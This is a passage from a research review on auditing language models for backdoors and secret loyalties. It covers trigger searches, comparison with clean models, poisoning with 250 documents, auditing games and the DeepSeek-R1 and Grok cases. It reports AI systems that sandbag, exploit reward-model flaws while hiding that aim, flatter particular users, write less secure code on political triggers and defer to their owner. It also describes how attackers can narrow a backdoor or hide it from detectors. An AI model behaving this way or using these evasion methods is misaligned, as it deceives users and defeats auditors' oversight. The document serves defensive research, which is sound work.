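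The auditor in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | Adds each of about 24,000 candidates to about 150 prompts and ranks them by how often the payload appears | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17 |
| Gradient-based search (three methods) | Keeps adjusting a short string to make the bad behaviour more likely | Never found the trigger |
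| Curvature filter | Measures how much a candidate weakens the link between the behaviour and the model's weights | Removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers |
| Pruning | Deletes half of certain parts of the network to remove the backdoor | At least halved the success of backdoors that stop refusals, but lowered general knowledge scores by about a quarter |

The look-up result is less impressive than it seems, because Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger among the candidates and tried each candidate at the position in the prompt where they had trained the trigger. A real auditor would also have to search for longer phrases. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, but trying every pair of those tokens on the same prompts would take about 86 billion.

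The gradient-based searches failed because they found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A string that causes bad behaviour therefore doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model. In one model, 97% of random candidates produced the payload, so the trigger's high rank didn't distinguish it from random strings. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th.

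The curvature filter helps separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. It uses a measure, *σ*, of how strongly a small change in the input alters the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusal. The filter computes *σ* with and without the candidate trigger in the prompt, then divides the first value by the second. Planted triggers usually gave a ratio of 0.8 or less, while most jailbreak strings gave a higher ratio. The filter can only check candidates that the auditor already has.

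A search for exact strings misses triggers defined by meaning, but these triggers are less precise. In one model with the Biden trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. An attacker who wanted a narrow trigger would instead have a backdoor that activates in many political conversations, where testers are likely to notice it.

Auditors also find such triggers hard to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger's meaning when they already knew the payload. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

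Hughes and colleagues also measured what an attacker loses by training a backdoored model to look normal on harmless prompts. The loss depended heavily on what the backdoor did. Backdoors that stop the model from refusing requests worked only 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without this extra training. Those that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time on the smaller models. On the largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, the training ruined the model's general abilities. It also roughly doubled the computing power the attacker needed.

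### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

If an auditor has a clean model for comparison, many more methods become possible. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to imitate the suspect, then look for prompts on which the imitation fails:

1. They run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer.
2. They train the clean model until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's.
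3. They run both models on new prompts and add up the differences between their activations across the layers.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. A large difference between the two models on a new prompt suggests that the suspect model is behaving unusually there.

The new prompts covered 518 topics, with ten prompts on each. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary messages about Harry Potter did not meet that condition, but the topic still ranked first among the 518. An auditor can therefore find the topic of a trigger without writing a prompt that sets it off.

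Haselhorst and colleagues scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means that all the topics related to the backdoor come first. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger was an arbitrary string. Such a string has no related topics, and the researchers do not expect the method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts. Microsoft's scanner does best on that kind of trigger, so an auditor has good reason to use both methods.

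These scores may somewhat overstate the method's performance. The researchers deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, and they warn that the four backdoors they made themselves may be easier to find than real ones. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each audit also requires a new training run.

The method exploits the attacker's wish to keep the backdoor from affecting responses to ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues trained six new versions of the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model. Triggered prompts then produced the payload between 13% and 48% of the time, down from 100%, and Harry Potter fell to between 9th and 86th in the ranking. They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

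That conclusion may be too strong. An auditor who read only the top ten or twenty topics would probably have missed the version that ranked 86th, which still worked 13% of the time. A coding assistant that weakened 13% of a target's programs could be very useful to a spy, and harder to catch than one that weakened them all. But the experiment covered only one backdoor, and others might lose more or less of their effectiveness when made harder to detect.

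Two papers from November 2026 compare a suspect model with the exact model it was fine-tuned from. Without running the suspect model, Khilar's method measures how strongly the changes to the early layers' weights act on each token in the vocabulary. It then subtracts the average for a few clean fine-tuned models and divides by their standard deviation. The method found nothing without this comparison to clean models, because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens.

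The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, across two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. But Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can hide a backdoor from it without making the backdoor any less effective.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several such methods on a 4-billion-parameter model. The best one translates changes in the weights into words, and its top ten words included one naming the hidden behaviour in 11 of 12 settings. But every method failed on at least one backdoor or on a version designed to evade it.

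They also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger as high in these models as in the backdoored ones. Finding an unusual phrase in the weights may therefore show only that the model saw it often in training, so the auditor still has to check whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

These two methods suit someone who downloads an altered copy of a public model and can also get the original. They are much less useful if the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, because then no clean original exists. The method from Haselhorst and colleagues is less restricted, since its clean model can come from a different model family.

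### Features that different backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether backdoors with different triggers and payloads work in the same way internally. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few of thousands of possible features. They ran clean and backdoored versions of one model on the same triggered prompts and noted which features differed most between the two.

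The researchers first studied three backdoors. One made the model answer harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it write "We are watching you". Five features were among the ten that changed most in at least two of the three backdoors. The researchers then tested these five on four other backdoors by strengthening or weakening the features while the model ran.

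Weakening one feature made a backdoor that mislabels the sentiment of a text 96% less successful. Weakening another completely stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. Strengthening a third produced the mislabelling on 89% of prompts that contained no trigger. The features therefore help cause the behaviour in at least some backdoors. No feature worked on every backdoor, and when the researchers used a different technique to plant the mislabelling backdoor, the best feature reduced the mislabelling by only 42%.

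*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar limit in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger did not always control the change of language. Disabling the feature that best detects a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

The shared features are promising but still weak as a detector. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its average AUROC was between 60% and 81%, depending on the model. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, even a classifier with an AUROC of 81% would catch only about 3% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

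The features may be more useful for preventing backdoors. When Mahmoud and colleagues blocked them during fine-tuning on poisoned data, one backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 3% and another's from 100% to zero. A developer could do this without knowing the trigger or which examples were poisoned. Blocking the features did not always work, and in one small model it reduced a backdoor's success rate only from 32% to 29%.

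This approach relies on different backdoors producing similar internal changes under ordinary training. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test attackers who know which features a defender is watching, so it is unknown what attackers would have to sacrifice to avoid those features.

### Why a careful attacker's backdoor may be harder to find

In most of these experiments, nobody changed the model after planting the backdoor. Someone who poisons pre-training data has to expect much more training afterwards, which may weaken both the backdoor and the traces it leaves. Poisoned examples also made up a large share of the data in these tests, from about 5% in the work by Haselhorst and colleagues and 10% in most of ToxScreen to half in Microsoft's. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues were a far smaller share of their pre-training data.

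The payloads were easy to recognise too. In Microsoft's insecure-code models, triggered prompts produced flawed code about nine times in ten. A saboteur who wanted to stay within the normal rate of programming errors would aim for a much lower rate, which would probably make the backdoor harder to detect through either the auditor's tests or differences in activations. A scanner would also have no string to recover if the backdoor were a secret loyalty with no fixed trigger phrase.

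The impossibility proofs do not cover attackers who only poison data. But Khilar cites three theoretical analyses that agree a backdoor is easier to detect when the model misbehaves more often and when the trigger stands out more from ordinary text. Rare triggers are therefore still a problem for an auditor who has access to the weights. Access helps most when the attacker has left some other trace, such as a memorised phrase.

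## Inspecting the training data and the finished model: the secret loyalty experiment

Lamerton and Roger trained small models to be loyal to a politician, then tried two ways of detecting the loyalty without looking inside the models. Black-box audits mostly missed it. Having another AI model read samples of the training data worked better, although the test was small and the poisoned examples were blatant.

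### Building a narrow loyalty

The researchers started from the 1.5-billion, 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open Chinese model. They wanted each model to encourage violence or sabotage only when the politician would benefit from the user acting on extreme views.

They trained the models on about 60,000 artificial conversations of three kinds:

- An extremist wants to help the politician, and the model encourages extreme action.
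- The conversation looks similar but does not meet the condition, and the model refuses.
- An extremist wants to help a different politician, and the model refuses.

The training also penalised a model for differing from the original on ordinary conversations. After training, the average difference on those conversations was below 0.006 in KL divergence, a standard measure on which 0 means identical.

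Lamerton and Roger then tested each model on 200 new conversations that met the condition, written by an AI model that had not written any of the training examples. The loyalty activated in about 70% of these conversations at every model size. It stayed inactive in at least 97.5% of conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at least 99% of those about another politician. An AI judge scored the conversations. It agreed with the researchers on 45 of the 50 they checked by hand, and its five mistakes were all false alarms, so the 70% figure may be slightly too high.

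### What narrowness cost

To find out what the counterexamples contributed, the researchers trained another 7-billion-parameter model without them.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Activated when intended | Stayed inactive when the condition was not met | Stayed inactive for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterexamples | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Without counterexamples | 77% | 78% | 81% |

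The model without counterexamples had learned a much broader rule. It activated in 39 of 100 conversations with extremists who opposed the politician, but in 5 of 100 with users who had no extreme views. It also encouraged supporters of other politicians, especially politicians who resembled its principal. It activated in 9 of 17 conversations with supporters of one of these other politicians, and in none of 11 with supporters of another.

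A tester is much more likely to find the broader loyalty by chance. If the tester plays an extremist supporter of some other politician in ten conversations, a model that activates 19% of the time has an 88% chance of activating at least once. Lamerton and Roger think the judge's mistakes inflated that 19% and that the real rate may be nearer 13%, which would still give a 75% chance. None of the models with counterexamples activated more than once in 100 such conversations, and a rate of one in 100 gives a chance of about 10%.

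The attacker therefore has a strong reason to include counterexamples, but must also write them and get them into the training data. The counterexamples may also have made the loyalty slightly less reliable, though the drop from 77% to 69.5% is small enough to be due to chance.

The loyalty was less reliable in conversations that did not resemble the training data. Petri, an automated auditor developed at Anthropic, tests a model by talking to it in the role of a user. When Petri was given the politician and the condition and played extremist supporters, the loyalty activated in 8 to 10 of 20 conversations with each of the three main models.

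The researchers also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data that was only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned conversations. The loyalty activated in 56–65% of the conversations that resembled the models' training, but Petri set it off only 0, 3 and 0 times out of 20. A loyalty that Petri cannot set off, even with full knowledge of it, would probably also fail to activate with many of the real users it was meant for. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker with better data could close this gap.

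The loyalty also used about 67 times as many training examples as a fixed-trigger backdoor. With the same set-up, the researchers trained a model to declare its love for the politician whenever a user wrote "I'm getting fed up with this sunset", and this backdoor worked every time after 896 examples.

That comparison understates how much training the simple backdoor needed. After about 1,000 examples, the backdoor worked but also misfired on 21% of inputs that did not contain the trigger. The misfire rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples, about 18 times as many as it took to make the backdoor work. The loyalty needed only about four times as many examples as the backdoor with the 1% misfire rate. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the loyalty's more complex behaviour, but its trigger was also more complex, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

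### What the auditors knew

The researchers audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five "static" techniques, which rely on prompts written in advance:

- They asked the model directly about its loyalty.
- They wrote the start of the model's answer, ending with words such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue.
- They did the same with what looked like the model's private notes.
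- They removed the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about the assistant's secret loyalty.
- They let the model write the user's messages as well as its own, so that it questioned itself.

Each technique produced 30 answers, or 150 per model at each level. The table gives the number that revealed the loyalty.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
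|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | 7 | 20 | 25 |

At level 4, individual techniques succeeded 0 to 17% of the time. All five revelations from the 7-billion-parameter model came from asking it directly. Knowing the condition but not the politician didn't help, probably because the models ignored extremists who supported any other politician.

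Only five of the 150 answers revealed the secret loyalty, but a real audit might need just one. The untampered models gave no such answers at any level. However, the researchers already knew what the loyalty was. They counted an answer only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour, because models often invent secret loyalties when asked leading questions. An auditor who knew only the politician's name would have found it harder to tell a real loyalty from an invented one.

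Petri did no better at the first four levels, where its scores for the tampered models were mostly indistinguishable from those for the originals. In an earlier version of the work, Lamerton and Roger noticed that the models trained with counterexamples usually behaved better than the originals, perhaps because the counterexamples had taught them to refuse. An auditor who looked only for bad behaviour might have judged the tampered model safer than the original.

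Even at level 5, bad behaviour did not prove that a model had been tampered with. The smallest untampered model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations with Petri, more than its tampered counterpart. Comparing a model's behaviour towards different politicians was more informative. When Petri replaced the principal's name with four others, the tampered 7-billion-parameter model scored higher for its real principal on three of four measures. In a similar comparison using the static techniques, 18% of its answers showed loyalty to its principal and 4–8% to the others.

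### Testing every principal and every condition

An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition could try every pair of the two. Suppose each pair needs 20 trials, the number of Petri conversations Lamerton and Roger used. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* counted about 25 high-priority principals and up to 2,000 others. The table's figure of 100 conditions is only illustrative.

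| Principals | Conditions | Pairs | Trials | False alarms at a 5% significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 50,000 | About 125 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 200,000 | 4 million | About 10,000 |

Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately broad list. Their view seems too pessimistic for the first row. If each conversation takes five minutes and the auditor runs 100 at once, 50,000 trials would take less than two days, although four million would take more than four months.

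The list of conditions is a bigger problem than the computing time, because there is no clear limit on which conditions an attacker might choose. If the attacker's condition is not among the 100, the search fails however many trials the auditor runs. Twenty trials may also be too few. If the tampered model activated half the time and a clean one a tenth of the time, 20 trials would usually be enough to tell them apart, but not if the tampered model activated only 15% of the time, as one of the diluted models did with Petri.

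An auditor could reduce the number of answers needed by looking for the principal first. Asking the 150 static questions about each of 25 principals takes 3,750 answers, and asking them about 2,000 principals takes 300,000. At level 4, these questions produced several revelations from each of the main models, but only one from each of two diluted models and none from the third. An auditor who relied on this shortcut could therefore easily miss a loyalty.

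### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden objective. They had four teams investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model's hidden aim was to exploit flaws in the reward model, the automated scorer that stands in for human ratings during training. The model had learned about these flaws from artificial documents, which said, for instance, that the scorer gave higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate and to numbers with unnecessary decimal places. Further training taught the model to conceal its aim.

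*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later replay in which AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools that inspect the model's internal activity and a tool that searches its training data were key to success. Anthropic warns that these success rates may be unrepresentative because it developed the agents on the same game.

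Black-box methods can stop working when a model is trained more thoroughly in concealment. Marks and colleagues used two techniques that make the model write as someone other than the assistant, and these revealed information about the reward model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, both rates fell to nearly zero after the concealment training.

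Unlike the original game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. It gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities in tests. These two performed badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but their makers had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

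After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. They then spent another 80 hours with permission to train the models, and got two right. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. It also worked only when the answer came from the task on which the model was underperforming, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not know which task that was. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that a search for hidden behaviour can easily produce false positives.

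AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with its best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue. The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Across all the tools, it averaged 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest.

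One AuditBench model gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so its trigger was narrow, much like a secret loyalty's. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. On versions without the stronger concealment training, the investigator followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues do not highlight a similar success on versions with that training.

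Lamerton and Roger used a similar self-questioning technique, but it found nothing at the first three levels. They collected only 30 answers per model at each level, using prompts written in advance, and did not follow up on the answers. A larger audit that followed up on clues might do better on their models. Their experiment is good evidence that a quick black-box audit can miss a narrow loyalty, but weaker evidence that every black-box audit would.

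### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger also looked for signs of the loyalty in the training data. They took 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data. They did not tell the model what to look for.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 |
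|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | About 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | About 3 |

These counts are so small that five out of seven is consistent with a true rate between 36% and 92%, and one out of three with a rate between 6% and 79%. They measure precision, the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned, not the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor found. Judging by the expected numbers in the last column, the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations.

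Precision fell from 71% to 33% as the poison became rarer. In each sample, the monitor gave the top rating to two harmless conversations, a false positive rate of about 2%, and those two made up a larger share of the flagged conversations when there was less poison to find. The fall in precision therefore does not show that the monitor got worse at recognising poison.

That was good enough for Lamerton and Roger's data. The one poisoned conversation that the monitor flagged in the most diluted sample gave practical guidance for political violence. Lamerton and Roger argue that such an example has no innocent explanation in post-training data, so finding one should be enough to start a full investigation. They are probably right about this payload, but an example of slightly insecure code could easily be an honest mistake.

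### Two hundred and fifty documents

The monitor's task was fairly easy because instilling the loyalty took so much poisoned data. A simple backdoor takes much less. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

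The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

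Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models also fit this pattern. When they added more ordinary conversations and kept the amount of poison roughly constant, the activation rate showed no clear trend. A bigger dataset therefore doesn't make the attack much harder, but it does mean the defender has more to read.

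The monitor would make too many errors to be useful at the scale of pre-training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each averages 1,000 tokens. A monitor that flagged 2% of harmless documents and 40% of poisoned ones would flag about 5.2 million documents, of which 100 would be poisoned.

Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, not the 287,000 in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation about filters. An attacker would therefore have to plant almost 50% more text, but the total would still be a tiny share of the hypothetical training set.

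The result covers only simple backdoors. Souly and colleagues tested backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, answer harmful requests, or switch from English to German. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted suggests that complex behaviour might take more, though they planted it at a different stage of training and did not look for the smallest amount of poisoned data that would work.

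Hiding all the poison in one place can also make the backdoor harder to plant. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each training update, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model must be trained on poisoned examples in multiple separate updates. If so, an attacker who put 250 poisoned documents into a single update to evade a random check of the training record would probably fail to plant the backdoor.

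### Why records help when filters fail

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that some poisoned data passes content filters. A careful record of the data is still useful even if nobody can recognise which data is poisoned, and three plans set out in Forethought's January 2026 note on data poisoning help to explain why.

| | Audit the trained model | Prevent model swaps | Keep tamper-proof records of all training data | What an attacker can still try |
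|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Yes | No | No | Replace the model after its audit |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | Add poisoned data secretly and get the model past the audit |
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Get poisoned data past the filters, then get the model past auditors who can read that data |

Under Plan B, an insider could add poisoned examples to a training run and delete them afterwards, so auditors would have only the finished model to inspect. Under Plan A, the examples stay on record, so the attacker has to make them look harmless to every filter invented later. Souly and colleagues make the related point that the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can adapt afterwards. A developer with complete records could recheck the training data with new filters while the model was still in use.

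Auditors could also use records to narrow their search, by looking for people and organisations that are treated unusually in the post-training data and then testing the model for loyalty to those. If this reduced a list of 2,000 principals to 40, the search in the earlier example would take 80,000 trials instead of four million. The attacker could try to avoid leaving such a pattern, but the success of training-data searches in the auditing game suggests that such clues can be useful.

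If someone discovers suspicious behaviour, the defender's task becomes easier. Banerjee and Aarne note that searching for the examples behind a known behaviour is more tractable than searching for every possible kind of poison. After finding those examples, the developer could trace where they came from, who approved them and which other models had learned from them. If it had only the weights, it would have to guess whether its other models were safe.

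These benefits require records that nobody can alter. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that accepts new data but does not allow changes, approval of any modification by more than one person, copies in several places, and regular checks of the data's fingerprints. The developer also has to show that the training run used the recorded data and nothing else, which systems such as Liu and Sharma's are meant to do.

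A perfect record still does not show that the data was clean. Forethought worries that attackers could test their poisoned data repeatedly against the developer's filter until some of it passes, so it suggests restricting knowledge of how the filter works. Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing that knowledge between teams, though they concede that this slows the work and may produce worse filters. They also propose occasionally planting known malicious samples to check that nobody has sabotaged the filter.

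Forethought suspected that leading companies were still at Plan C. It thought they would more likely than not reach Plan A before poisoning could cause a catastrophe, but might have only Plan B if AI advanced very quickly. It therefore suggested putting about 55% of new research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A, though it described the whole note as rough.

One of Forethought's ideas for Plan B is to plant several passwords in the model and train it to ignore them, in the hope that it also stops responding to the attacker's password. Forethought offers this as a question for research, not as a method known to work. If experiments show that defenders can win only with complete records, companies may have to start building record-keeping systems well before the danger arrives.

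## Conditional behaviour found in deployed models: DeepSeek-R1 and Grok

In 2025, outsiders found that two widely used AI models behaved differently when a prompt touched on certain political subjects. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code. Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Neither behaviour seems to have been a deliberate backdoor. But researchers had not planted these behaviours for an experiment, so the people who found them could not be sure beforehand that there was anything to find.

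### Political words and insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security firm CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details about a customer affected the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Its researchers prepared 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The plain version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a type of customer, a political detail or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers ran every combination five times, which gave 250 responses for each version and 30,250 in total.

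The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app could not have affected the results. Another AI model graded the security of each program. A person also graded 85 of the programs, and compared with those grades, the AI grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With the plain prompt, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

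The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the baseline also comes from 250 independent programs, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons. CrowdStrike had 120 altered prompts to compare with the plain one, so even an unbiased model would probably show three or four such gaps. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the drops in security that CrowdStrike names all involve subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The grader's mistakes probably don't explain the pattern, since they would have made the gap look smaller if the grader was equally unreliable on both kinds of prompt.

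The difference in refusals was much larger. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described Falun Gong as a sensitive group and then planned the program in detail, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike concluded that this behaviour must come from the weights, since there was no outside filter.

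### Why this is probably not a backdoor

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. That training could have taught the model to associate a word like "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could then have affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training with a narrow aim causes bad behaviour in unrelated tasks.

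Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but an accident fits the evidence better than sabotage. A saboteur would not want the model to refuse nearly half of all requests for Falun Gong, because the refusals draw attention to subjects the saboteur wants testers to overlook. The small effect on code is less informative, since a careful saboteur would also keep the error rate close to normal. Training data that paired these subjects with insecure code would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor, but DeepSeek released only the weights.

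CrowdStrike found the same bias, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This gives some support to Banerjee and Aarne's warning that a model can pass a hidden disposition to another through the text it writes.

### Grok and Elon Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within two days users had noticed something odd. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to Gizmodo, the words "Considering Elon Musk's views" appeared on the screen while Grok worked. It consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of these 64 sources concerned Musk.

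The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports that the model's visible reasoning included the point that Musk's stance could provide context, "given his influence". Grok then searched Musk's posts on X for the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. But when another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

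According to The Decoder, users saw similar searches for Musk's views when they asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when they asked for the best type of mango.

xAI had not told the model to do this, at least not in its system prompt. Willison had Grok print the prompt and found no mention of Musk, only an instruction to look for sources on all sides of a controversial question. Willison's best guess was that the model knew xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so when someone asked for its opinion it looked for Musk's. A change of wording supports this guess. When Willison asked "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", Grok wrote a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides.

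On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from the model's own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This instruction didn't change the model's weights, so the tendency could return with a different prompt.

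In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues cite a deployed model that consulted one individual's views as a reason to study secret loyalties. But anyone could read Grok's searches, so its behaviour was not secret, and looking up Musk's opinions is not the same as advancing his interests. The case is more relevant to the dispute about how much training a loyalty needs. Grok connected itself to its owner, apparently without anyone intending it to, which slightly strengthens the argument that models already contain information about who their likely principals are.

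Users found Grok's behaviour quickly because a common kind of question triggered it and the searches were visible in a single conversation. No single program could have revealed DeepSeek-R1's bias, because about one in five of the programs it wrote for ordinary prompts was vulnerable anyway. CrowdStrike published its findings ten months after the model's release.

### Changing one detail at a time

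Both investigations compared prompts that differed in only one feature. An auditor could do the same by swapping a target organisation's real details for invented ones.

The number of runs a tester needs depends on the size of the difference and how common the behaviour is without the feature. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 410 programs written with the feature and 410 without it. Refusals are much easier to detect. If a model refuses 45% of requests for one customer and almost none for others, a tester who sends ten requests for that customer has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one refusal. Testers can also improve the comparison by using the same tasks with both prompts, as CrowdStrike did, because a difficult task may lead to insecure code whoever the customer is.

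Testers still have to guess which feature to change. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate in a Chinese model. A backdoor trigger such as the name of an unreleased product would be much harder to guess.

It is also difficult to change only one thing between two prompts. Willison's two questions differ by only a few words, but one asks for the model's own opinion and the other for a general judgement. The plain prompt in CrowdStrike's study did not mention any place, so a fairer comparison for "based in Tibet" would be a prompt that names an uncontroversial place. CrowdStrike included prompts about customers in the United States and others about customers run by the Islamic State, which could show whether the model writes worse code for any customer with a bad reputation. But it did not publish separate rates for either group.

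In *OPBACKDOOR*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained coding assistants to give rude users excessive documentation. The assistants' reasoning seemed plausible, and AI inspectors that read it usually missed the behaviour until they compared matched logs from two programming problems.

### A million false alarms

The company that runs a model could instead monitor every interaction, which avoids having to guess the trigger but produces many false alarms.

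Suppose customers use a model a billion times and a backdoor activates in 1,000 of those uses. The monitor has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the bad cases, and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 990 true alerts and about a million false ones. In general, if *p* is the share of uses that are bad, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

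*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

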